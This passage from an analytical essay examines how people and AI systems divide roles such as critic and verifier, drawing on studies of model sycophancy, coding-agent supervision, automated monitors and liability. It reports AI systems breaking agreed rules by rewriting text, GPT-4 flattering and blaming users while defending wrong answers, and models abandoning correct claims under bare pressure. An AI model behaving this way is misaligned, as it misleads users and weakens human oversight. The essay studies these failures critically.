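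This kind of lapse is easy to understand because a language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, together with any standing instructions from the developer. Its promise to point out problems is one line of that text. By the twentieth turn, pages of other text may follow that line, and in a very long conversation the software may shorten or drop the earliest turns.

If a colleague had broken the agreement, the engineer could complain and expect that to restore it. Complaining to the system restates the rule, which may help, but she shouldn't treat its apology as a new commitment. It is safer to put the rule in the standing instructions or repeat it with each new section of the report. She can also give the system a read-only copy of the report, so that any rewriting stays in the chat.

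### Whether a party needs something at stake

The engineer's case depends on what she can cancel. A more general argument would rule out negotiation with an AI system however well it behaved. According to this argument, an agreement binds a party only if that party would lose something by breaking it, such as money, reputation or goodwill. A language model loses none of these when it breaks an agreement by rewriting a paragraph, and in a new conversation it may have no record of the rewrite. Its acceptance therefore doesn't bind it, and negotiation requires a binding agreement.

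The argument's weak point is the assumption that an AI system can't be bound by an agreement if it has nothing to lose by breaking it. Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will burn his letters unread. If she reads them after his death, nobody will know and she will lose nothing, but she will still have broken her word. The promise bound her because she owed something to her friend. The argument should therefore be that an AI system can't owe anyone anything, which is harder to establish than that it has nothing to lose.

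One reason to expect people to keep their agreements is that they would lose something by breaking them. An engineer can rely on a contractor she has never met if he would lose his deposit by walking away. She has no such reason to rely on an AI system, so she needs evidence of how it has behaved.

One reply to the argument is that behaving in the right way is enough for negotiation. This resembles the functional account of epistemic authority, which holds that a system can be an authority without having beliefs. A system might propose listing every problem before the engineer changes anything, refuse to confirm the load calculation until it has the measured thickness of the steel, and keep to both terms for the rest of the conversation. The engineer could then rely on those terms when planning her work, as she would on a colleague's promise, whether or not the system owed her anything.

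This is a good reply for practical purposes, but refusal is a demanding test. Suppose a system accepts 99% of the roles it can fill and 99% of the roles it can't. The engineer can't tell from its acceptance whether it will do the job. She can learn something from a "yes" only if the system tends to refuse roles it would perform badly.

### The developer as the other party

Another reply is that the user is really negotiating with the company that built the system, since the company sets much of the system's role in advance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend.

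The Model Spec also ranks the parties who can give instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The engineer is a user, so her rule against rewriting ranks lowest. If a firm sold her a report-writing application and had told the model always to offer revised text, an instruction she had never seen might override her rule.

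A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversation and other context to infer what people want. A model that did this well would treat the engineer's rule as still in force. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between a rule from the first turn and an ambiguous request in the twentieth is one such difficult case.

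Microsoft has proposed a stricter order of priorities for its own models, ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Its draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the system could make the engineer's paragraph clear only by rewriting it, it should leave the paragraph alone and tell her why. When the article was published, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

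Unlike a model, a developer clearly has customers and a reputation to lose, and it can sign a contract. But an ordinary user doesn't negotiate with the developer either. She can't propose a change to OpenAI's Model Spec and expect an answer, and OpenAI can revise it without her agreement. Like a passenger buying a train ticket, she can accept the terms or choose another service.

A large customer may be able to do more. The council could ask a supplier for a system that returns comments and never revised text, with a refund for each failure. The supplier could refuse, or ask for a higher price. The council and the supplier would be negotiating in the strict sense, but the AI system would be the subject of their agreement, not a party to it.

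Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, may be the closest a model comes to helping set its own terms. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, and several Claude models contributed to it, but that is different from being free to reject it. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it helps shape whether later models will object to it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so to know whether a model keeps to a role, we have to observe what it does when a user disagrees with the model.

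### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

An early study of such disagreements found that a model produced arguments for its answers when people tried to check them. In the study, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Randazzo and colleagues followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

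When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its original conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. It sometimes blamed the consultant, once replying that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

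The consultants were trying to act as verifiers, but each time they checked an answer, the system produced more arguments for it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concluded that the whole practice of keeping a "human in the loop" is compromised. That goes too far, because people can check an answer without asking the system that produced it. The researchers themselves recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output.

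The data are from 2023 and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is useful mainly as an example of how this failure can look. Some of GPT-4's behaviour was also a reasonable response to the prompts. Many asked it to clarify or justify its suggestion, and a request for justification naturally produces reasons in favour. A consultant who wanted to challenge the suggestion could have asked for the best case for a different brand. Persistence is also appropriate when the recommendation is right. The problem is that GPT-4, according to Walsh, defended wrong answers just as firmly.

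### Later models under challenge

Later measurements also show the opposite failure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, published in September 2026, tested 14 models on 210 questions that each called for a fact, an explanation or advice on subjects such as health, law and history. After each answer, the researchers sent a scripted challenge in mild, medium or strong terms. The challenges disputed the answer, its evidence, the model's competence or its right to give advice. The researchers recorded 32,340 replies.

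The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1%, and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. The challenges contained no new evidence; a typical one was "That's completely false." On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so a model that gave up a factual claim was nearly always giving up a right answer. The reply percentages also include explanations and advice, for which backing down may sometimes be sensible.

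The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 40%. More capable models did not consistently yield less. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers placed in their top group, yielded to the user 26 percentage points more often than the average model.

One kind of challenge disputed the model's role directly, with words such as "You're not qualified to advise on this." Models stood by their advice 6.7 percentage points less often than usual after this challenge, the largest drop for any challenge to advice. For one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the drop was 26.4 points from its own average. When the challenge was instead about the evidence for the advice, models stood by it 9.4 points more often than usual. A user can therefore sometimes get a model to abandon its advice by disputing its right to advise, without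 finding anything wrong with the advice.

The model passed authority to someone else in 57% of the replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, often by recommending a doctor or lawyer. This could be a proper refusal of a role the system shouldn't hold, or a way to avoid a question it had answered well. The classification doesn't distinguish between the two.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its claim. Models apologised to, praised or agreed with the user in 85% of replies, and openly resisted in 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those left the original claim unchanged, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. An engineer who reads "You're right, I apologise" will need to compare the new answer with the old one to see whether the claim has changed.

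Another language model labelled the replies. Two human experts who labelled a sample agreed only 69% of the time on what had happened to the claim, mostly because they disagreed about how much it had changed. They agreed more often on whether the model had kept or dropped it, so the figures for dropped claims are more reliable than those for softened ones. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the best ones now available.

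The study provides much less evidence about stubbornness, because only about 33 to 44 of the 980 first answers to factual questions were wrong, so the models had few chances to defend a factual mistake. The paper also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who found that models were overconfident in their first answers but overreacted when contradicted. The same model can therefore appear stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next.

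### Why both failures undermine a role

Suppose the engineer has given the system the role of critic, and it objects that her figure of 600 comes from drawings made before the steel rusted. She might reply with a measurement showing that the rust is only on the surface, or just insist that the drawings are fine. A useful critic would usually drop the objection if she gave the measurement, but not if she only insisted. The table compares three critics, using invented figures.

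| Critic | Drops the objection after a good answer | Drops it after a bare denial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Responsive | 90% | 10% | 9 |

The ratio measures what the engineer learns when the critic drops an objection. If she thought her answer was equally likely to be good or bad, a responsive critic's withdrawal should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 90%. A stubborn or compliant critic leaves it at 50%, because that critic's reaction doesn't depend on whether her answer was good. With either one, she has to judge the objection as if she were working alone.

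Other roles fail in similar ways. A compliant verifier will approve a wrong load calculation if the engineer insists on it, so its approval only repeats her own opinion. A stubborn generator argues for its draft when she tries to check it, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. If she gives way, the system becomes the authority on her report, although she asked only for a draft.

The same weaknesses affect the rules that define a role. The engineer may have banned rewriting because she knows she will be tempted to accept machine-written paragraphs when she is tired. A compliant system will drop the rule as soon as she hints that she wants help, which is when she most needs the rule. A stubborn one might go on refusing after she has finished the technical work and has a good reason to want help with the wording. The system has to distinguish a reason for changing a rule from mere pressure to change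 it.

A single figure for how often a model keeps its claims can't show whether it makes this distinction. A model that keeps 65% of its claims may keep the right ones and drop the wrong ones, or it may keep 65% of each. The engineer could test this herself with ten sound objections the system has made to earlier reports. She would answer each objection in two copies of the conversation, once with a measurement that settles it and once with a flat denial. If the system dropped nine objections after the measurements and one after the denials, she would have good evidence that it responds to reasons. If it dropped seven and five, ten objections would be too few to tell.

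## What keeps a division of roles stable and what changes it

Suppose the engineer reworks every load calculation the AI system gives her in January, but only one in five by June. Either the system has taken over most of the verifier's role by then, or nobody is doing that part of it.

She may have revised the division deliberately after seeing evidence. If she reworked 60 calculations and found no mistakes, she could reasonably decide to check only a sample from then on. Sixty clean results are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, so she shouldn't cut back too far. She may instead have drifted through habit, skipping a calculation one busy afternoon and then skipping more, without deciding to check less. Or the council may have reassigned the role by issuing a procedure under which she checks one calculation in five.

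By June her working day looks the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, an observer would need records of how her checking changed and some way to see how she responds to new evidence.

| Kind of change | Pattern in the records | Tasks affected | If she starts finding more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate revision | One person changes soon after learning something | Those the evidence covers | She checks those tasks more |
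| Drift | Checking declines gradually, with no date of decision | Often spreads to tasks she has never tested | She changes little |
| Reassignment | Many people change on the same date | Whatever the rule covers | Little changes until the institution revises the rule |

Asking her is less reliable, because someone who has drifted can easily think of a good reason afterwards. It would be better to watch what she does after finding several mistakes in calculations for riveted beams. If she goes back to checking riveted beams and leaves the rest alone, her checking follows the evidence. If she corrects the mistakes and carries on as before, her checking is probably habit.

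Drift can become policy, as when a council discovers that nobody is reworking the calculations and writes this into its procedure. An institution can also change people's roles before they have evidence of their own. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta aimed, as of late 2025, to have AI agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. A programmer who started using an agent to meet that target may not have concluded that it worked well.

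### Zhai's calibration cycle

In Zhai's theory, trust, the division of work and accountability are three implicit contracts that users revise through repeated four-step calibration cycles. A user sees an output and evaluates it by checking it, comparing it with another source or simply accepting it. She then reacts with a feeling such as confidence, relief or doubt, and adjusts what she does next time. Between adjustments, people rely on "default configurations", familiar ways of using the system that save them from rethinking the arrangement for every task.

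For example, a student asks an AI system to summarize a history chapter, compares the summary with the book and finds an invented date. She feels uneasy, and from then on she checks dates but nothing else. The cycle helps explain why students in surveys often say they are satisfied with a system but doubt its accuracy. They may have learned to trust it for only some things.

Almost nothing could disprove this account as it stands, because even accepting an answer without thought counts as evaluating it, and the theory is consistent with a user relying on the system more, less or just as much as before. A more testable claim is that people adjust their reliance because of what they learn about the quality of the output. That would be false if people who had seen a system make many errors came to rely on it as much as people who had seen it make few. Researchers could test this by randomly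 assigning people a more or less accurate system for several weeks and telling them which answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments come close to a short version of this test. People's confidence did not clearly fall when they received more wrong answers and nobody pointed out the errors, but people who got feedback and monetary rewards rejected more of the wrong answers. This fits the testable version if people have to notice errors before they adjust, although the rewards may explain some of the difference.

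Noticing errors depends on checking, and this can make the cycle misleading. If a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and a user checks a share c of them and spots a share d of the errors in those, then

errors she notices, as a share of all outputs = e × c × d

Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its user spots 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. She will notice errors in 8% of all outputs if she checks every one, 4% if she checks half and 0.8% if she checks one in ten. If she assumes the unchecked outputs were right, the system will seem to improve as she checks less, which gives her a reason to check even less although its accuracy hasn't changed. She can avoid this by calculating the error rate only from the outputs she has checked, since she will find errors in about 8% of those however many she checks.

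### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed field data on how people change their supervision of an AI agent. Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs programs, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

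Users can also interrupt the agent while it is working. Those with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could well be an improvement. Someone who must approve 200 harmless steps may start clicking "yes" without reading, and would do better to watch for the few steps that matter.

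The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. A user who approves actions one at a time can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop one only by interrupting, so her interruptions may rise even if she pays less attention. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the technology site The Decoder wrote of the same data that they "don't intervene much more often".

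Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. Anthropic found that, in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came after the user had already received enough help. If those shares also hold for experienced users, experienced users interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

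A rough calculation shows how much the approval setting could explain. Let m be the share of turns that users interrupt when approving by hand, and a the share when approval is automatic. If these rates stay the same as users gain experience, and sessions of both kinds have similar numbers of turns, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The change of setting could account for the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of automatic turns and 1% of manual ones. If the real difference is smaller, experienced users must also be interrupting more often under the same setting. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show whether they are.

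Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default they never liked. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

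None of this shows whether people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns. An excellent supervisor who interrupts 72% of those turns and 2% of the others will interrupt 9% overall. So will a useless supervisor who gets impatient at random and interrupts 9% of both kinds of turn.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know which turns had gone wrong. They could trace bugs found later back to the sessions that produced them and check whether experienced users had let more or fewer through. They would also need to follow the same people over time. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which isn't enough to track most people's habits. Randomly assigning new users to manual or automatic approval would help separate the effect of the setting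 from differences between the people who choose each one.

Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that greater trust can be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the pattern that deliberate revision of roles should produce. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff probably know its weaknesses better than most users do.

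For now, the data fit Zhai's cycle and ordinary drift equally well, because both predict gradual change with experience and the figures don't show how a user's adjustments related to the quality of the outputs she had seen.

### When the agent stops itself

The AI system's behaviour also affects the division. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. In both cases it returned to the user a decision she might not have known she had to make.

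Having an agent stop to ask questions is a useful safeguard when a person isn't watching every step, provided the agent can detect its own uncertainty. An agent that misinterprets a request with high confidence will not stop to ask about it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A role can also change while the user's habits stay the same. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. If a later version asked half as often, a user who relied on those questions would make fewer of the decisions. To an observer, this would look like reassignment, since many users' roles would change on the day of the release. The developer would be responsible for the change, rather than the user's employer.

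### What capability changes first

As AI systems have become better at programming, they have taken over much of the generator's role. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

People have kept more of the other roles. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that people remained involved as AI automated parts of its AI research, and that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Greater AI capability had shifted much more of the coding to AI than of the steering. Steering can take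 one sentence or a day of argument, so the 88% figure doesn't show how much work people did or whether they checked the result.

That is still the latest figure for human steering at DeepMind. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This suggests that AI's part may have grown since October, but doesn't show by how much. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will never fully drop human oversight. A promise like this keeps people in a role without specifying how much of the work they will do.

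Figures from Anthropic show how fast steering can change. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the most recent figure. Yang Chen's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* (2026), a report in Chinese, explains that Claude "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but a job description that was accurate in February could have been badly out of date by August.

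AI capabilities advance unevenly across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. An organisation could sensibly let such a system check training runs while people keep writing the difficult code. That would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the machine generates and the person verifies.

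A more capable generator also changes the checker's job without anyone reassigning it. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub propose changes through pull requests, which others can review before accepting. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March and over 40% in September, when the number of agent-drafted requests reached 110 million, about six times the March figure. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests grew about two and a half times in six months. If the same reviewers had the same hours, each request would get about 40% of the attention it got before. Some requests go to projects where nobody reviews anything, so the actual drop in attention may be smaller. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the next bottleneck.

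One response is to have AI do some of the checking too. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. At that rate, automated review would be valuable alongside human review but a poor replacement for it.

### Four ways to allocate liability

Greater AI capability favours giving roles to the machine, while liability tends to keep some of them with people. A doctor who will be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis has a reason to keep checking the AI system's output even when it is usually right. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes what they do.

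Researchers randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from Chinese medical licensing examination questions. For each case, doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, doctors could revise theirs.

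The control group received no rule about responsibility. The full-responsibility group learned that the doctor alone would answer for the diagnosis, while the equal-responsibility group learned that doctors and the AI's developers would share responsibility. The dynamic group saw reminders of accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
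|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap runs from 0 to 1, and smaller is better. It seems to compare each doctor's average confidence with her score over the ten cases. If Liu and Wu had averaged the gaps case by case, the dynamic group's 0.040 would mean that its doctors had almost no confidence in their wrong diagnoses, which is hard to believe since they chose to submit them.

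Full responsibility made no clear difference. The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group was 9.6 points less accurate than the control group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The equal group's confidence was clearly a worse match for its accuracy.

Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the system and changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly from each other in this reliance, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The groups had similar initial accuracy and saw advice from the same model on the same cases, so the difference must lie in which diagnoses they changed. How much a person relies on a system is therefore a poor measure of how well they perform the verifier's role.

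Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally made doctors feel less personally accountable, but they did not measure this. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the dynamic rule from the effect of its timing. A reminder at the moment of disagreement may work mainly by prompting the doctor to think again, regardless of its message about liability. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompt, at the same moment, to a group of doctors who bear full responsibility.

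The groups were also small, and no patient could be harmed or sue. The doctors knew which rule applied to them, and real liability might affect them more strongly than a statement on a screen. The experiment is good evidence that how responsibility is presented to doctors can change their diagnoses, but weaker evidence about what a change in the law would do.

### Answering for what one cannot check

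Liability can give someone a reason to check a result without making her able to check it. In the signature-only arrangement, the engineer is liable for a bridge report but relies on the system's own statement that the calculation is correct. One objection to this arrangement is that she is the verifier in name only.

In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) says that a genuine relation of responsibility requires someone who bears it, a claim or decision that it covers, an expected action, a standard, an audience that is owed a justification, and a consequence for failure. "The outputs should be verified" specifies an action, but not who must perform it, by what standard, or what happens if nobody does.

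Poudyal looked for such relations in the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education. AI appeared as an actor 2,050 times, more than students or teachers, but no sentence described it as responsible for anything. Students appeared more often with verbs of knowing, judging and verifying. These results show that researchers readily describe AI as doing the work while holding people responsible for it, but titles and abstracts can't show how universities assign responsibility in practice.

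The objection is right about verification. The engineer with the signature-only report meets all of Poudyal's requirements: she has to confirm that the beams' resistance exceeds the effect of the load, she owes the council a justification, and she could lose her licence. But she still can't verify the report if she has forgotten how to do the calculation, has no measurements or has only ten minutes for the whole report. The requirements should also include having the skill, information and time to do what others expect of her.

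Making someone answerable for work she can't check herself can still be useful. An employer can answer for its workers' mistakes without inspecting every job. This gives an injured person someone to claim from, and gives the employer a reason to hire carefully and inspect some of the work. Similarly, an engineer who can't check the steel herself may be able to refuse to sign until a corrosion specialist has checked it. Her role is to decide whether anyone has verified enough. She becomes a figurehead if she can't refuse, or if she would lose her job for refusing.

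At a large enough scale, nobody can verify each decision. Yang Chen reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, and that an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A person who spent one second on each decision would need over 30 years to review a billion. Someone can still be responsible for the monitor, by testing what it misses and deciding what it should block. That person can't learn either of these things from the share of decisions it blocks, because a low share could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

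### Conditions for a stable division

A division of roles can last for bad reasons. The signature-only arrangement may last a long time because nobody checks the reports, so nobody finds the error that would discredit it. A division is worth keeping if the people and systems continue to perform their roles and the division changes when there is good evidence that it should.

That requires errors to become visible. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. It expects the move from approving steps to monitoring them to be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, and a bridge report is closer to that kind of work. The council could make errors visible by load-testing a few randomly chosen bridges each year and telling the engineer how the system's figures compared. Minor difficulties also help. Research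 that Anthropic summarises found that friction with Claude is often productive, because seeing where it misunderstood a request pushes people to clarify what they want and stay engaged.

Whoever holds a role also needs a reason to perform it when it matters. In the physician experiment, a general statement of full responsibility changed little, while reminders tied to disagreement were associated with much better diagnoses. The council could ask the engineer for a short written reason whenever she approves a figure that differs from her own. Liu and Wu warn that such prompts may lose their effect as people get used to them, so the council may need to replace them over time. Under Bastani and Cachon's paradox, a checker paid by results also costs more to keep attentive as the system improves.

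Finally, someone must have the power to reassign the role. No single radiologist in the Swedish screening trial could have decided that most scans needed only one reader, but a screening programme can make that change and reverse it if more cancers appear between screenings. Similarly, if the system doubles the number of reports on the engineer's desk, she can see that she no longer has time to check them all, but she can't hire a colleague or cut the number of reports. Unless someone at the council can, she will have to delay the reports or sign some of them unchecked.

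## What different divisions do to epistemic agency

An engineer who signs reports for a council could become less and less able to explain why they are correct, even if the division of roles stays the same for years and every report is correct. She would be losing epistemic agency, a person's capacity to form, test, revise and answer for their own beliefs. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the capacity to start, monitor, check, coordinate and take responsibility for the processes that produce one's knowledge.

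Choosing freely is not enough for epistemic agency. An engineer who decides to approve every draft unread has chosen freely, but has formed no judgement about any of the bridges. Kuhn and colleagues, citing a paper by Brod, add that such a choice may be less free than it looks, because a system that always supplies a good answer for little effort rewards people for not thinking. Someone who rarely works alone may also lose the ability to tell when she needs help.

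*Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that a responsible judge must be the source of her own epistemic acts. On this view, a system that gives someone a verified conclusion has replaced her agency, even if the conclusion is accurate. An engineer who carefully measures a beam with a faulty gauge does exercise her agency, even though she gets the wrong answer.

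Kuhn and colleagues also distinguish owning an output from owning the reasoning behind it, which they call generative ownership. Their example is a graduate student who has a language model draft her argument, polishes the wording and submits a fluent article. She gets the credit but struggles when someone asks her to defend the central claim.

Feeling ownership of the work is different again. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a technology executive felt strong ownership of graphic novels that AI had illustrated, and a lawyer said, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it". Rewriting a letter might mean checking every argument in it or only changing its tone. The ownership ratings that Maier and colleagues collected also measure a feeling, not whether people could have defended their ideas.

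### Two engineers with the same report

Suppose two engineers each correctly report that a rusted beam can resist 450 kilonewton-metres and that the council should therefore limit lorries to 180 kilonewtons. The first worked out the limit and then had an AI system criticise her reasoning. The second read an AI draft, found it plausible and approved it.

A haulier then asks whether a lorry weighing 240 kilonewtons could cross if its weight is split equally between two axles four metres apart. This lorry is a third heavier than the limit, but on a 10-metre span it causes a bending moment of at most 384 kilonewton-metres (again ignoring the beam's own weight and safety factors). The first engineer knows that the limit came from PL/4, which assumes that the whole load is at the middle of the span, so she can see that the lorry may be able to cross. The second engineer has only the figure of 180,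 so she may turn the lorry away without knowing that she could have let it cross.

The difference becomes more serious if an inspector finds a crack near one of the supports. The first engineer knows that her report doesn't cover the crack, because she calculated only bending in the middle of the beam. The second may think that the bridge has already passed. She doesn't understand what her conclusion depends on, so she can't tell when to revise it and can't answer for it when someone asks.

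She could still gain that understanding without writing the report herself. Kuhn and colleagues compare two peer reviewers, one who reconstructs a paper's argument and looks for gaps, and one who only checks that it sounds plausible. Both exercise oversight, but only the first exercises epistemic agency. Neither reviewer wrote the paper, so a person can make someone else's reasoning their own. If the second engineer had reworked the calculation before approving it, she would have been as well prepared for the haulier as the first engineer was.

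Her inability to do this alone matters less if the AI system is always available. She could ask it about the two-axle lorry and probably get the right answer in seconds. But she can ask about the crack only if she realises it matters, and constant access doesn't help when the system is wrong. How much she needs her own understanding therefore depends on whether anyone relies on her to catch the system's mistakes. The council does when it treats her signature as a check on the load calculation, but nobody does when the system formats her footnotes.

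### Hints or answers

To find out what people can do on their own after working under a given division of roles, researchers have to test them without the AI. Kuhn and colleagues cite Weidlich and colleagues' argument that much research reporting benefits for learning measured people's performance while they still had the tool.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues avoided this mistake in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, some with a version whose safeguards made it give hints instead, and some without AI. All then took an exam unaided.

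According to *Generativism* (Li and Zheng, 2026), students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam than students who practised without AI. If the students without AI averaged 60 marks on the exam, the chatbot group would average about 50. A version of the chatbot that gave hints removed the harm but produced no lasting advantage.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", letting it solve the problems and missing the practice they were meant to get. They may also have felt so well prepared that they studied less for the exam. Either explanation fits the result for hints, because a student who has to finish the solution herself gets the practice and finds out what she can't do.

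GPT-4 is now an old model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found no significant difference in learning between model versions. This is weak evidence that the effect carries over to current systems, because the stronger version it discusses was GPT-4. A better model could make the problem worse by giving students fewer wrong answers to notice.

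Kuhn and colleagues report that in experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), 61% of participants with AI access used it mainly to get solutions, and their unaided performance fell below its earlier level. Another 27% used it for hints and clarification, and their unaided performance improved. Because the two groups had started with similar scores, Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the way people used the tool made the difference. But the people who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, which similar starting scores don't rule out.

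In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase, but they may already have been struggling when they asked for it. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to get either hints or answers, so their experiment is better evidence that the AI's role caused the difference between the groups.

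Some kinds of AI help may work better than hints. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a plain chatbot, a teacher-style chatbot and a working scenario in which learners wrote, ran and debugged programs with an AI system's help. The working scenario produced the largest gains, but only 54 people took part.

### AI as a tutor in cancer diagnosis

A medical experiment separated AI's role in training from its role in the work itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, recruited 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital with almost no skill at reading lung scans. After an hour's lecture, each student watched one of two 25-minute workshops by the same expert. In one, an AI system had outlined suspicious nodules on the scans, measured them and estimated the probability of cancer, and the expert explained its annotations. The other workshop had no AI input.

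Each student then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. Half the students from each workshop saw the AI system's annotations during this test. The researchers knew the right answers from tissue samples for the cancers and three years of follow-up for the harmless nodules. Students also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 10:

score = total confidence in right answers − total confidence in wrong answers

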